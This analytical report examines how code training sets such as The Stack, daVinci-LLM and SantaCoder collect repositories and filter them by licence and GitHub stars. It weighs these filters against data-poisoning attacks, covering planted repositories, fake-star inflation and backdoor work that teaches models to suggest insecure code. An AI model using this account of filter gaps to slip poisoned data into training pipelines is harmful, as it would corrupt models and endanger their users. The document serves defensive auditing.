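# Popularity and quality filters in published pipelines for code training data

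## Code training sets, quality filters and planted repositories

A code training set is a large collection of source files used to train a language model to write and complete programs. Most of the files come from GitHub, where programmers publish and share software. Model developers copy public code in bulk, discard much of it with automatic filters, and use the rest in pretraining. This is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Anyone can publish a file on GitHub, and a crawler may pick it up. Attackers can exploit this through data poisoning, which means placing content in training data so that the finished model misbehaves as they want, for instance by recommending insecure code.

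A GitHub repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. Any account can star a repository to bookmark it, and dataset builders often use the number of stars as a measure of popularity. A fork is a copy of a repository under another account, which GitHub records as a copy. A licence sets out what other people may do with the code. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow reuse with few conditions, copyleft licences such as the GPL require derived works to carry the same terms, and many repositories have no licence. A planted repository is a public repository that an attacker creates or alters so that its files enter a training set and poison it.

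### From repository to model

Hugging Face published *The Stack v3*, the July 2026 edition of a series of open code datasets, both before and after most of the filtering, so readers can use its documentation to trace a file through the whole pipeline.

Hugging Face compiled its crawl list from every repository that appears in GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity, and every GitHub address known to Software Heritage, an archive of source code. For each one, the crawler fetched the repository's page, with its star and fork counts, and a single snapshot of the default branch, the main line of the project. It skipped forks with fewer than five stars and did not keep the contents of binary files or files above 5 MB. When the crawl ended on 7 August 2025, it had covered 224 million repositories and 43.9 billion file entries.

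Software then identified each file's programming language and stored identical contents only once. A licence scanner read the licence files and applied what it found to all files in the same folder and its subfolders. Hugging Face excluded files under non-permissive terms and kept those with a permissive licence or none. The pipeline then grouped near-duplicates, which are non-identical files whose text similarity exceeds a set threshold, and kept one file from each group. Simple rules about form removed more files, including most of those in which fewer than a quarter of the characters are letters. Last, a detection model replaced passwords, keys and email addresses with placeholders, and the pipeline regrouped the remaining files by repository. The resulting training set contains 15.9 TB, or about 4.9 trillion tokens, from 173 million repositories.

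*Seed-Coder* (2025), by contrast, removes duplicates before a language model judges quality. This order matters to an auditor because files removed as duplicates never reach the later filters. Each module can also run by itself, so the team can add new data without repeating everything. The filtering rules change slowly. *MidTool* (2026) still adapts the limits on line count, line length and share of letters from StarCoder, an open code model released in 2023.

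Many training sets also start from existing ones. *Common Corpus* (2025) built its code collection from the first two versions of The Stack. It kept only permissively licensed code, applied the file rules written for version 2, and added a rule excluding files that are at least 75% digits, which left 283 billion tokens. Reusing a dataset this way carries over its builders' decisions, so a test that nobody ran on the source stays missing unless a later team adds it.

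The final stage is mixing, where developers decide how much code to include alongside ordinary text and how often to repeat it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) gives unusually concrete figures. Its developers took repository code from Nvidia's Nemotron datasets, which pair real source files with synthetic material generated from them: code reviews, questions and answers, refactored versions, step-by-step dialogues and translations into other programming languages. In the first phase of pretraining, the model trained on the real code three times and the synthetic material twice, for about 2.1 trillion tokens counting repeats. It trained on all of this data once more in the annealing phase that followed. A file that passes the filters can therefore be used several times in training, partly in the form of another model's paraphrases.

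### What the filters are for

The best-supported reason for filtering is that it raises benchmark scores. In *The Stack*, which introduced the first version of the dataset, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2023) trained small models of 350 million parameters on differently prepared subsets of Python code and compared them on short programming problems. Removing near-duplicates improved the results in every experiment. Developers also describe their other filters as ways to improve quality. The multi-step filtering in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is meant to remove "low-quality, unlearnable data", and *daVinci-LLM* (2026) presents its minimum star count as a first "quality gate".

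Legal caution explains the licence checks. The version history of *The Stack* gives an example. BigCode, the collaboration between Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow that built the early versions, removed three copyleft licences (the MPL, EPL and LGPL) in version 1.1 and expanded its list of permissive licences to 193. It also began removing the code of programmers who had asked to be left out.

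Filtering also saves compute, because each pass over the data is shorter. The full version of The Stack v3 is 113.7 TB, and the training version is 15.9 TB, about a seventh of that.

These documents cover security much less. BigCode removed some files flagged as malicious in version 1.2 and called the removal "not exhaustive". For version 3, Hugging Face lists no malware scan among the processing stages and warns that the dataset may contain malicious code. This is partly understandable, because the builders were trying to remove noise, such as logs, raw number tables, compiled output and many copies of the same library. But an attacker, unlike noise, can adapt to the filter. Most of the rules also measure form, and a program that calls a cryptographic library with an insecure setting has much the same form as one that calls it safely. A quality filter may still stop a planted file, but its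 benchmark gains are not evidence that it does.

### The poisoning threat model of 2020

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020), which shaped later work on poisoned code models, showed that an attacker could teach a code completion system to recommend bad security choices. One example is ECB, an encryption mode that leaves repeated blocks of a message recognisable in the encrypted version. The paper covers two kinds of attacker. A model-poisoning attacker tampers with the trained model by training it further on chosen files. A data-poisoning attacker can only add files to public repositories that the developers will use, and has no other access to the training process. This attacker does not need to know the model's exact architecture and does not alter what users type into the finished system. Someone who plants a repository is a data-poisoning attacker, so the results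 that Schuster and colleagues obtained by tampering with the model cannot be assumed to apply to planted repositories.

The data-poisoning attacker still has to get the files into the corpus. Schuster and colleagues assumed that developers typically select popular repositories by GitHub's star rating. In the 2020 GitHub archive they used, about 600 stars were enough to put a repository among the top 5,000 for Python. They thought an attacker could overcome this obstacle, because any user can star any repository, so one person with many accounts can inflate the count, and some services claimed to sell stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) has since measured manipulation on a large scale, analysing 18,617 repositories with suspected campaigns.

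The assumption was sensible for its time. The team followed the same practice, taken from earlier work on code completion, when it built its own training corpus. It ranked repositories by stars, took the top 3,400 that had usable files, and trained on 2,800 of them. Stars are a convenient way to choose a few thousand repositories. The Stack v3 training set draws on 173 million, roughly sixty thousand times as many, and a corpus of that size cannot be filled with popular repositories alone.

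Later papers still included popular repositories in their threat models, though their claims varied in strength. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*, described practitioners who crawl popular repositories, "e.g., more than 600 stars". In 2020 that figure was the star count of the 5,000th Python repository. Li and colleagues used it as an example of a collection rule but named no pipeline that applied it. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, made the weaker claim that manipulated stars can make poisoned repositories more visible to people who collect data. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, again described attackers who inflate popularity figures to raise a repository's ranking before victims collect its code.

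*TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that developers download a large dataset from untrusted sources such as GitHub and vet it little, and that the attacker controls some of it. Its threat model does not depend on stars. Like Yan and colleagues, Aghakhani and colleagues were concerned with fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training that adapts an existing model to a task. A company assembling a modest Python set for fine-tuning may well rank repositories by stars, much as the researchers did in 2020, while a company assembling trillions of tokens for pretraining has strong reasons to include repositories with fewer stars.

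### Hard filters, tie-breaks and recorded signals

Whether a planted repository needs stars depends on what a pipeline does with the star count, and "uses stars" can describe quite different operations.

A hard filter removes any file or repository that fails a test. If the test is a minimum number of stars, the filter is a star threshold. *daVinci-LLM* applied a threshold of 10 stars to its own crawl of GitHub, but not to the Nemotron code it also used, which was collected separately with its own licence filtering and duplicate removal. *You Autocomplete Me* also used a hard filter, with a cutoff that depended on the star counts of other repositories.

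A popularity tie-break only chooses which copy to keep among files that the pipeline has already identified as duplicates. When identical files appear in several repositories, the pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* favors the copy from the repository with more stars and forks. The tie-break doesn't affect files that exist in only one place, so it doesn't remove original text from obscure repositories.

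A recorded signal is a value that the builder stores with a file but does not act on. For example, The Stack v3 marks vendored files, which are third-party code kept inside a project's own folders, and leaves the mark in the training set for users to act on if they wish. A recorded signal excludes no files unless someone downstream filters on it, and its presence in a dataset does not show that anyone has done so.

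The Stack v3 uses the star count in all of these ways. The crawler downloads a fork only if it has at least five stars. Among near-duplicates, the star count is the first tie-break, ahead of the number of forks, the presence of a permissive licence and the age of the repository. The dataset also records the star count of every repository, and a preview of the training data opens with small personal projects that have zero stars and zero forks. Original repositories have no popularity requirement, although a reader told only that the pipeline "uses stars" could easily assume they do.

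The same distinction applies to licence checks and detectors of generated code (files written by a program such as a compiler), which can either remove files or only label them. The steps that remove data are the relevant ones for a poisoning risk assessment.

### Which pipelines are public

The Stack is the most open of the pipelines described here. The release of version 3 includes a filtered training set, a fuller corpus that keeps the near-duplicates, the thresholds, and the code that built it, so an outsider can check whether a given repository was included and, if not, which step removed it. *Seed-Coder*, *daVinci-LLM* and *Beam Model Technical Report* only describe their filters, sometimes with exact cutoffs, and a written description can leave out a step or reduce it to a phrase such as "multi-step filtering".

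The pipelines behind most leading commercial models, including those that power widely used coding assistants, are not public. In 2022 ServiceNow's *BigCode collaboration introduces The Stack* contrasted the project with research groups that had released code models without their training data, and in 2026 Hugging Face still wrote that most code models learn from data "that is never released". Outsiders cannot tell whether the closed pipelines use star thresholds, malware scans or poisoning checks that no open project has tried, or closely resemble the open ones. Findings about The Stack or *daVinci-LLM* therefore apply to those pipelines and to models trained on their output, and applying them to closed pipelines is conjecture.

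## How repositories are collected and checked for licences

Every pipeline, open or closed, starts with a list of repositories and a copy of their contents. The source of the list and the date of the copy limit what the training set can include before any quality filter applies.

### Lists, crawls and dates

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, describes a dataset collected in May 2020 from 54 million public GitHub repositories. The collection yielded 179 GB of unique Python files under 1 MB, and rules about the form of files reduced this to 159 GB. OpenAI did not release the data, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes a given repository.

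For the first version of The Stack, BigCode took repository names from GH Archive, which logs public events such as forks and issue comments but holds no code. The logs from 1 January 2015 to 31 March 2022 contained 220.92 million different names. Between November 2021 and June 2022, BigCode tried to clone all of these repositories and obtained 137.36 million, about 62%. Others had disappeared or become private in the meantime.

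The event log is a very weak filter, because a single logged event in seven years was enough to put a repository's name on the list, and further events made no difference. The crawl date had a larger effect, since BigCode found nothing it could copy for over a third of the names. A malicious repository that GitHub takes down before the crawl never enters the dataset, but if it disappears a week after the crawl, the copy remains until the dataset's maintainers remove it.

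Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, took the code for The Stack v2 from Software Heritage, an archive that periodically crawls public repositories. They started from the archive's records of 6 September 2023, took the most recently crawled state of each GitHub repository, and kept the latest commit (saved change) on its main branch. They also merged repositories with identical contents. The result was 3.28 billion unique files from 104.2 million repositories, according to BigCode's dataset page, *the-stack-v2*.

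Under this method, a repository had to be public when Software Heritage visited it, but it did not have to exist on GitHub when BigCode assembled the dataset. The date of the last visit differs between repositories. Releases before version 2.1.0 contained some repositories that Software Heritage listed as unreachable or private, and BigCode removed them in that version.

The Stack v2 also drew on material outside the repository snapshots, including issue discussions, notebooks, documentation and pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change into a project. Lozhkov and colleagues dropped pull requests that nobody had approved or merged. In a project with several maintainers, a second person has probably looked at the changes that remain. The rule is much weaker evidence of review in a repository with one owner, who can merge their own pull requests.

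Hugging Face left most of these extra sources out of version 3 and went back to crawling GitHub directly. This version covers only source code and Jupyter notebooks. The Software Heritage part of its crawl list dated from 18 May 2025, so a repository created between then and the end of the crawl on 7 August could reach the list only through GH Archive.

Only 15.6 billion of the crawl's 43.9 billion file entries, just over a third, point to code that a model could learn from. Hugging Face lists the remaining 28.3 billion as stubs, which record a file's path without its contents. About 13.5 billion of these are binary files, files above the size limit, or special entries such as symbolic links. The other 14.8 billion are text files whose programming language the software could not identify.

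The crawler did not copy commit history, so the dataset lacks text that an owner had deleted in an earlier commit and text on side branches. The dataset also treats a file that had been public for a day the same as one that had been public for ten years. A repository may have changed considerably since the crawl, but Hugging Face stores the identifier of the commit it copied from each one, so an auditor can retrieve that version from GitHub if it still exists.

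### Opt-out requests

Programmers can ask BigCode, which maintains The Stack, to leave out their code. For the first version, a programmer had to fill in a form and then open an issue from their GitHub account to prove that they owned it. BigCode then removed all public repositories under that username from the next release. The later procedure, described in BigCode's *Datasets*, also lets owners name single repositories, commits or issues. BigCode stores accepted requests to keep the same code out of future versions, and requires people who download the dataset to update to the latest permitted version.

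Few people have used the opt-out procedure. Before training StarCoder2 on The Stack v2, the team announced the run on X and invited removal requests. Lozhkov and colleagues report that 91 users and organisations responded with requests covering 1,561 repositories, and that the team removed 22,066 files from a collection of billions.

Timing further limits the effect of opting out. The paper gives 20 November 2023 as the deadline for requests, but according to BigCode's changelog, version 2.0.1, on which StarCoder2 was trained, excludes only repositories that opted out before 20 October. Requests made between then and 9 April 2024 took effect in version 2.1.0, too late for StarCoder2. In *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint on the dataset's discussion page, the user arborelia objected that Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1 after version 2.1 had dropped the user's repositories. This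 is one user's account, but removing repositories from a new version does not withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

The right to request removal belongs to the repository's owner, who may not have written the code. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a discussion among users of the Linux distribution NixOS, a contributor wanted the project's repositories removed from version 3 but had no authority to file the request for the organisation. Another participant asked how the procedure treats forks. Read literally, BigCode's rules cover repositories that the requester owns, so copies under other accounts would stay in the dataset.

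Opting out does little for security, because the owner of a planted repository has no reason to do it and an honest maintainer would first have to discover that somebody had tampered with the project. BigCode also invited users of the first version to report malicious code by email so that it could remove the files from a later release, a process that doesn't depend on the owner.

### How the licence rule changed

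A dataset builder can learn a repository's licence from the setting the owner chose on GitHub's website, which GH Archive records, or from text in the repository itself. For the first version of The Stack, GH Archive supplied a licence for 26.4 million repositories. BigCode ran a detection program on the other 110.9 million, which predicted the licence in each file likely to contain one and gave each prediction a confidence score. Overall, 82% of repositories had no detected licence. The most common licence was MIT, at 9.6% of all repositories, followed by Apache 2.0 at 2.7%.

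BigCode treated a repository as permissive only if every licence found in it was permissive. It excluded repositories with no licence and those under copyleft terms. This reduced the collection from more than 29 TB to 3.1 TB across the 30 languages in *The Stack*.

Identical files often sit in many repositories with different licences. BigCode kept such a file if at least one repository containing it had a permissive licence. This rule retains MIT-licensed files that somebody copied into a GPL project. It also accepts every copy of a GPL file if even one person wrongly copied it into an MIT project, as BigCode acknowledged.

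Keeping only permissively licensed code lowered benchmark scores in BigCode's small-model experiments on Python. BigCode compared near-deduplicated code under all licences with permissive code only, using HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. With 100 attempts at each problem, the model trained on all licences solved 44.0% and the permissive one 37.0%. Both models processed the same number of tokens, so the permissive model saw each file in its smaller dataset more often, which may explain part of the gap. Removing near-duplicates raised scores more than dropping the licence rule did, and with near-duplicates removed, the permissive model matched the scores published for a Codex model of similar size.

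BigCode began to keep files with no licence in the second version of The Stack, which Lozhkov and colleagues call the main difference from the first. They still excluded copyleft code, because they were unsure how its developers regarded its use in training and because there was relatively little of it. They also excluded files under commercial licences. After near-duplicate removal, the data for 32 popular languages grew from 0.9 TB in the first version to 6.5 TB in the second. The new rule accounts for only part of the increase, since the second version also included later code and used a different archive.

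Keeping unlicensed files is legally awkward because the usual copyright restrictions still apply to code published on GitHub without a licence. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news article about version 3 by the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that these files grant the public no right to reuse them. Whether training a model infringes copyright is disputed. According to *The Stack*, some writers regard a model as a derivative work bound by the terms of its training material, while others think that exceptions such as fair use in the United States apply.

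### One folder tree under the rule

The second version had no repository-level licence for 96.93% of its repositories, so BigCode used the folder rule that version 3 later took over. ScanCode, an open-source licence detector, reads the files whose names suggest a licence, and each result covers that folder and everything below it. For version 3, Hugging Face spells out how the rule resolves conflicts. A small invented project shows the effect:

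```
invoice-tool/
├── LICENSE          (MIT)
├── main.py
└── lib/
    ├── dates.py
    └── parser/
        ├── COPYING  (GPL-3.0)
        └── parse.py
```

The names `LICENSE` and `COPYING` match the search pattern, so ScanCode reads both files. `LICENSE` is in the top folder, and its MIT licence applies to the whole project. `COPYING` applies only to `lib/parser/`. The pipeline labels `main.py` and `dates.py` permissive because only the MIT licence applies to them. It excludes `parse.py`, which inherits both licences, because the one in `COPYING` is non-permissive. The training set may therefore contain `main.py` without the parser it calls.

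If the project had no `LICENSE` file, the pipeline would change the label of `main.py` and `dates.py` to "no licence" but still keep them. It would still exclude `parse.py` because of the GPL text next to it.

Suppose that the developer copied `parse.py` from elsewhere without `COPYING`. The only licence covering the file would be the MIT licence at the top of the repository, and the pipeline would label GPL code as permissive. A copyright notice in the opening comment of `parse.py` would not change this, because this step uses file names to choose which files to scan.

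For the first version of The Stack, BigCode would have judged a project containing both MIT and GPL licences as a whole. If GH Archive recorded no licence for the project, the detector would find both, and BigCode would discard every file that had no identical copy in a permissively licensed repository. The newer method handles mixed projects more precisely, but it is also more lenient, because a project passes in full if the software finds no licence text in it.

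### Datasets with stricter rules, and models with none documented

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) set out to build *The Common Pile v0.1*, an 8 TB collection, solely from public-domain and openly licensed text. For its code, the project filtered the second version of The Stack again and kept only repositories with an open licence, according to *Stack V2*, Common Pile's page for that subset. Where a repository had several licences, all of them had to be on the list of permissive licences from the Blue Oak Council, a group that reviews and rates licence terms. *RedPajama* (2024) describes a shorter list for its first dataset, which accepted GitHub projects only under Apache, BSD or MIT licences.

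| Dataset | Permissive licence | No licence found | Copyleft licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex training data (2021) | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| PolyCoder (2022) | kept | kept | probably kept |
| The Stack v1 | kept | removed | removed |
| The Stack v2 and v3 | kept | kept | removed |
| RedPajama, first dataset | Apache, BSD and MIT only | removed | removed |
| Common Pile, code subset | kept | removed | removed |

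PolyCoder, an open code model, appears in the table because *The Stack* identifies its training data as built without a licence filter. The same paper notes that OpenAI disclosed nothing about licences for Codex. PolyCoder's developers released a catalogue of the repositories and files they downloaded, so outsiders can work out what a licence filter would have removed, but they can only guess for Codex.

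Common Pile's rule is stricter than BigCode's, but it relies on BigCode's licence labels. If ScanCode missed a GPL notice in the second version of The Stack, Common Pile missed it too.

### What a licence can tell an auditor

Uploaders choose the licence of their own repositories. Anyone can add the standard MIT licence text to a project, and neither GitHub nor the dataset builders check that they wrote the code or had the right to license it. ScanCode recognises the wording of a licence, but its output doesn't show who wrote the files, why they published them or whether the code is safe. An honest project and a planted one with the same licence file therefore receive the same label. The two latest versions of The Stack also accept repositories without a licence file.

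Licence rules also happen to prevent some poisoning. An attacker who gains access to an existing GPL project and alters it will not reach The Stack through that project, because the pipeline excludes files that it recognises as copyleft. This protection does not cover files that somebody copies elsewhere without their licence. GPL projects are a small share of GitHub by number, although some, such as the Linux kernel, are very large. For the first version of The Stack, each of the most common GPL labels covered less than half a percent of repositories.

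Version 3 contains information that is more useful than the licence for tracing authorship. Hugging Face records the account that owns each repository, whether that account is an organisation, when the repository was created and how many commits it has. These details could help an investigator find, for example, a cluster of repositories created by related accounts in the same week. The pipeline does not reject any repository for its age, owner or number of commits.

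### Reuse in later models

Few teams do this work from scratch. Google's BigQuery service offered a snapshot of GitHub code that developers could filter with a database query, and *The Stack* lists AlphaCode, BLOOM, CodeGen and InCoder as models whose training data included it. Different organisations developed these four models, which all came out by 2022. The same file from the snapshot could be in all four training sets, depending on what each developer filtered out.

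The Stack has since played a similar role. BigCode trained StarCoderBase on the first version and the StarCoder2 models on the second. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* lists Nvidia and the programming-tool maker JetBrains among the other companies that trained models on earlier versions. EngGPT2 uses StarCoderData, the dataset prepared for the original StarCoder. Common Corpus and Common Pile took code from The Stack and filtered it by licence, so models trained on them also depend on BigCode's crawl.

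Other pipelines also reuse Nvidia's Nemotron code data. The German-English model of July 2026 used it for its repository code, and *daVinci-LLM* combined it with its own crawl. Nvidia publishes *Nemotron-Pretraining-Code-v3* openly under a Creative Commons licence that requires attribution, with a tag for the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model.

A single decision to admit a repository can therefore affect models whose developers never looked at that repository. The star threshold in *daVinci-LLM* did not apply to the Nemotron code, and a poisoning check on the team's own crawl would also have missed any poisoning already in the reused data.

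If BigCode removes a planted repository from the newest version of The Stack, teams that copied an earlier version keep the files until they update, and models already trained on them do not change. To find out whether a model was exposed, an auditor therefore needs the name and exact version of every dataset used to train it. BigCode publishes this for StarCoder2, down to the release number.

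## Star counts as a filter for repositories

Several dataset builders have used GitHub stars as a rough measure of a repository's quality because stars come, at least in principle, from people other than the uploader. The simplest method is a star threshold, which keeps only repositories with at least a set number of stars. GitHub shows the count alongside each repository's other details, so builders can apply the threshold before downloading any files.

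### Thresholds from 2020 to 2026

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) built the Pile, an 800 GB mix of English text and code that developers later used to train the open models GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. For the code, they collected only repositories with more than 100 stars, an idea borrowed from WebText, an earlier corpus of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. They also skipped repositories of 1 GB or more and dropped files above 100 kB, which were mostly repetitive generated code or data. From the remaining 630.64 GiB, they took a random 95 GiB to limit the Pile's overall size. They left further quality filtering to future work, so the star count was the main quality filter.

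To train the open model PolyCoder, Xu, Alon and colleagues cloned the most popular repositories in 12 programming languages in October 2021 (*A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, 2022). They required at least 50 stars and took up to about 25,000 repositories per language. Python and JavaScript reached that cap, so their effective cutoff was probably higher than 50 stars. Only 4,991 Rust and 1,497 Scala repositories qualified. Xu and colleagues kept 254 GB of code from the full list of 147,095 repositories.

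Both datasets took GitHub code only from repositories that met the star threshold. Later teams applied the threshold to one of several sources. *YuLan* (2024), a technical report on an open language model, describes first selecting GitHub repositories by popularity, for example those with "over 100 stars as of March 12, 2023". The model was also trained on the first version of The Stack, which has no such rule, so code from a permissively licensed project with three stars could still enter its training data.

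*daVinci-LLM* kept only repositories with at least 10 stars from its own crawl of GitHub. This is the most recent documented threshold among the pipelines described here. The crawl supplied 187 billion of the 598 billion code tokens, and the rest came from Nvidia's datasets and from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The team wrote that the threshold keeps only repositories "with demonstrated community adoption".

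*Data Darwinism Part I* (2026), which describes what appears to be the same 187-billion-token crawl, gives a slightly different account. According to its text, the team removed repositories with fewer than 10 stars to ensure "basic quality and maintenance activity", but its table of data sources labels the crawl "star>5". The difference may be left over from an earlier draft, but a reader can't tell from these documents whether a repository with seven stars was in the training data.

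Other builders document no star threshold for original repositories. The three versions of The Stack have none, and OpenAI's account of the Codex data includes rules about files but none about popularity. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023), in *StarCoder*, started from version 1.2 of The Stack and chose 86 of its 358 programming languages, mainly by amount of data and language rankings. Eighteen volunteers then reviewed sample files to decide which file types to keep.

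### SantaCoder's test of four filters

BigCode had a practical reason to test the assumption behind thresholds, because it was about to train its first code models and could still change the data. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SantaCoder*, started from 268 GB of Python, Java and JavaScript files from version 1.1 of The Stack. Near-duplicate removal and simple rules about the form of files had already reduced this base set, and the team had taken out files containing problems from the benchmarks. They then tried four extra filters, applying each one separately to the base set:

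- The star filter kept files from repositories with at least five stars.
- The comment filter kept files whose ratio of comments to code, counted in characters, lay between 1% and 80%.
- The near-duplicate filter repeated the removal of similar files with a lower similarity threshold, so that it caught more of them.
- The tokenizer filter removed files with unusually few characters per token, which were mostly of poor quality.

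The star filter removed by far the most data. It reduced Python from 75.6 GB to 26.6 GB, Java from 110 GB to 35.8 GB and JavaScript from 82.7 GB to 20.8 GB, a total loss of about 69%. More than 40% of the files came from repositories with no stars. Ben Allal and colleagues calculated that raising the threshold from 5 stars to 10, the number that *daVinci-LLM* later used, would have removed only another 5% of the data.

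The team trained one model on the base set and one on each filtered version. Each of the five models had 1.1 billion parameters and processed 118 billion tokens, which took 3.1 days on 96 graphics processors. The team tested the models on HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short programming problems, with both sets translated from Python into Java and JavaScript. The main measure was pass@100, which estimates how often at least one of 100 attempts at a problem passes its hidden tests.

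The star filter lowered pass@100 on both benchmarks in all three languages. HumanEval scores fell from 0.35 to 0.30 in Java, from 0.33 to 0.30 in JavaScript and from 0.36 to 0.31 in Python, and MBPP scores fell by four or five points. Ben Allal and colleagues describe the overall drop as 3 to 6%, while the rounded scores in their appendix differ by 3 to 5 points. The model also did worse with only one attempt. None of the other three filters lowered the HumanEval pass@100 score in any language, and the stronger near-duplicate filter raised it by one to four points.

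A second test, fill-in-the-middle, removes one line from a working solution and measures how often the model restores exactly that line. The task is similar to what programmers ask of an editor when it completes code between two existing lines.

| Training data | Size | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base set | 268.3 GB | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Five-star filter | 83.2 GB | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
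| Comment filter | 215.8 GB | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Stronger near-duplicate filter | 215.5 GB | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Tokenizer filter | 254.4 GB | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The five-star model scored lowest in Java and Python and tied for lowest in JavaScript. The model trained with the tokenizer filter, which removed only about 5% of the data, scored highest or tied for highest in every language.

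Ben Allal and colleagues concluded that the star filter hurt the model by reducing the quality of its training data as well as the quantity, which fell to less than a third. Their evidence was that the five-star model's HumanEval score had fallen behind early in training.

A rough calculation supports their reasoning. At about three characters per token, 118 billion tokens are about 350 GB of text. Training therefore made a little more than one pass over the base model's data and about four passes over the five-star model's data. Repetition can only hurt performance after the first complete pass, which the five-star model would have finished about a quarter of the way through the run. Any gap that appears before then must come from the choice of training files.

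The experiment lacked a direct control, such as a sixth model trained on a random 83 GB of the base set, which would have made the argument stronger. The filter also raised Python's share of the data from 28% to 32% and cut JavaScript's from 31% to 25%. That shift could explain some of the loss in JavaScript but hardly the loss in Python.

The five-star model did well on one test, which was writing docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers attach to Python functions. It scored 18.04 on a measure of similarity to the original text, the best result among the five models, against 17.67 for the base model. Ben Allal and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of Python in its training data, though popular projects may also have better documentation. They overlook this result when they conclude that star filtering lowered performance "across all benchmarks".

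For the final model, SantaCoder, the team combined the comment filter with the stronger near-duplicate filter and left out the star threshold.

### OpenCoder and the loss of diversity

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *OpenCoder*, which describes an open code model and its training set. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on their original code data and another on only the data from repositories with at least five stars. The model trained on the original data again did better on the benchmarks. They show the scores only as curves on a chart, so the size of the gap is less clear than for SantaCoder.

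They also compared the two models' training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. The five-star model had the lower loss, even though it wrote worse programs. Huang and colleagues assume that code from starred repositories is of better quality but less diverse. On this account, the lack of variety makes the code easier to predict but leaves the model less able to solve new problems.

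Huang and colleagues base their claim of lost diversity on a plot of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of each file. Files from starred repositories had a visibly different distribution from the full set. They even claim that such a plot can predict the damage without training a model. They add that the "filtered data" still contains a lot of well-structured code rich in algorithms, which is an argument against the threshold only if "filtered data" means the files that the threshold removed.

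The explanation is plausible and fits the SantaCoder result, but it is an interpretation of one plot and one pair of loss curves. The five-star model would also have a lower loss if it had trained for more passes over its smaller dataset. Two groups have found that a five-star threshold hurts small models, but neither tried a higher threshold or a larger model.

### The case for a threshold

Despite these results, the 2026 pipeline *daVinci-LLM* still uses a star threshold. It also passes its crawl through the file filters from OpenCoder, which argued against such thresholds.

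The best argument for a star threshold is that it saves computing resources. *daVinci-LLM* groups its processing steps by how much computation and judgement they need, and puts fixed rules early because they need no trained model, run on ordinary processors and remove a lot of data in a way that people can inspect. A star threshold uses fewer resources than most such rules because a repository that fails it never has to be downloaded. Huang and colleagues found that nearly 75% of the files in their GitHub collection were exact copies of other files. A team that clones everything has to download and store all of those copies before it can discard them. Xu and colleagues trained PolyCoder on a single machine with eight graphics processors, and their largest model took about six weeks. They could work with 147,095 repositories on that scale, but not with 100 million.

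The two experiments also differ from *daVinci-LLM* in how much of the code they filtered by stars. In SantaCoder and OpenCoder, the five-star data was the model's only code. In *daVinci-LLM*, more than two thirds of the code tokens came from sources that the team did not filter by stars, and these may have restored much of the variety that the threshold removed. Nobody has published a test of this mix.

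A star threshold saves little when someone else has already crawled the repositories. A team that starts from The Stack, for example, downloads files that BigCode or Hugging Face has already collected and deduplicated. The threshold then serves only as a quality filter, which is how SantaCoder tested it.

### Stars as a condition for forks

The third version of The Stack uses a threshold of five stars, as in the SantaCoder experiment, but only for forks. Developers often fork a project just to propose a change to it, and many forks never diverge much from the original. Skipping these forks saves the crawler from fetching files that near-duplicate removal would discard later. A fork with several stars is more likely to be a separate project, such as one that took over after the original maintainers stopped.

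The rule therefore loses far less useful code than applying the same threshold to all repositories. Skipping a fork that is identical to its original loses nothing as long as the crawl includes the original. When somebody has improved an unstarred fork, the dataset misses the improvement. The rule also keeps out a tampered copy of a well-known library if GitHub records it as a fork and fewer than five accounts have starred it. It does not keep out tampered code in the original project or in new repositories.

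### How many stars are fake

A star threshold assumes that the stars come from people who looked at the project. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption across all of GitHub in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*. An earlier version had 4.5 million in its title. The current version uses GH Archive's records of 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024.

StarScout, the tool from He and colleagues, looks for two patterns. The first is an account that stars one repository, does almost nothing else and then becomes inactive. The second is a group of accounts that repeatedly star the same repositories at around the same time. Such a group must include at least 50 accounts and at least 10 repositories, with at least 25 of the accounts starring each repository within the same 30 days. The method for finding these groups comes from Facebook, which had used it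 to detect fake likes.

Either pattern can occur innocently. Somebody may open an account, star a friend's project and never return. Fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal, so having fake stars does not prove that a project's owners sought them. StarScout therefore has a second stage that looks for repositories with a spike in suspected fake stars. In at least one month, the repository must have gained more than 50 of them, and they must make up more than half of that month's stars. Suspected fakes must also make up more than 10% of all the stars the repository has ever received.

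The first stage found about 6 million suspected fake stars in 26,254 repositories. The second reduced this to 3.81 million, given by about 301,000 accounts to 18,617 repositories. The paper's title uses the first, less strict count. Suspected fakes never made up more than about 1% of all stars given in a month, but they were concentrated. In July 2024, the worst month, 16.66% of repositories that received 50 or more stars had suspected campaigns (3,499 repositories).

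Nobody outside GitHub can check whether a particular star is fake, so He and colleagues tested the tool indirectly. They ran it against a known malware campaign and found that it detected 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts. They also checked which of the flagged repositories and accounts still existed in January 2025:

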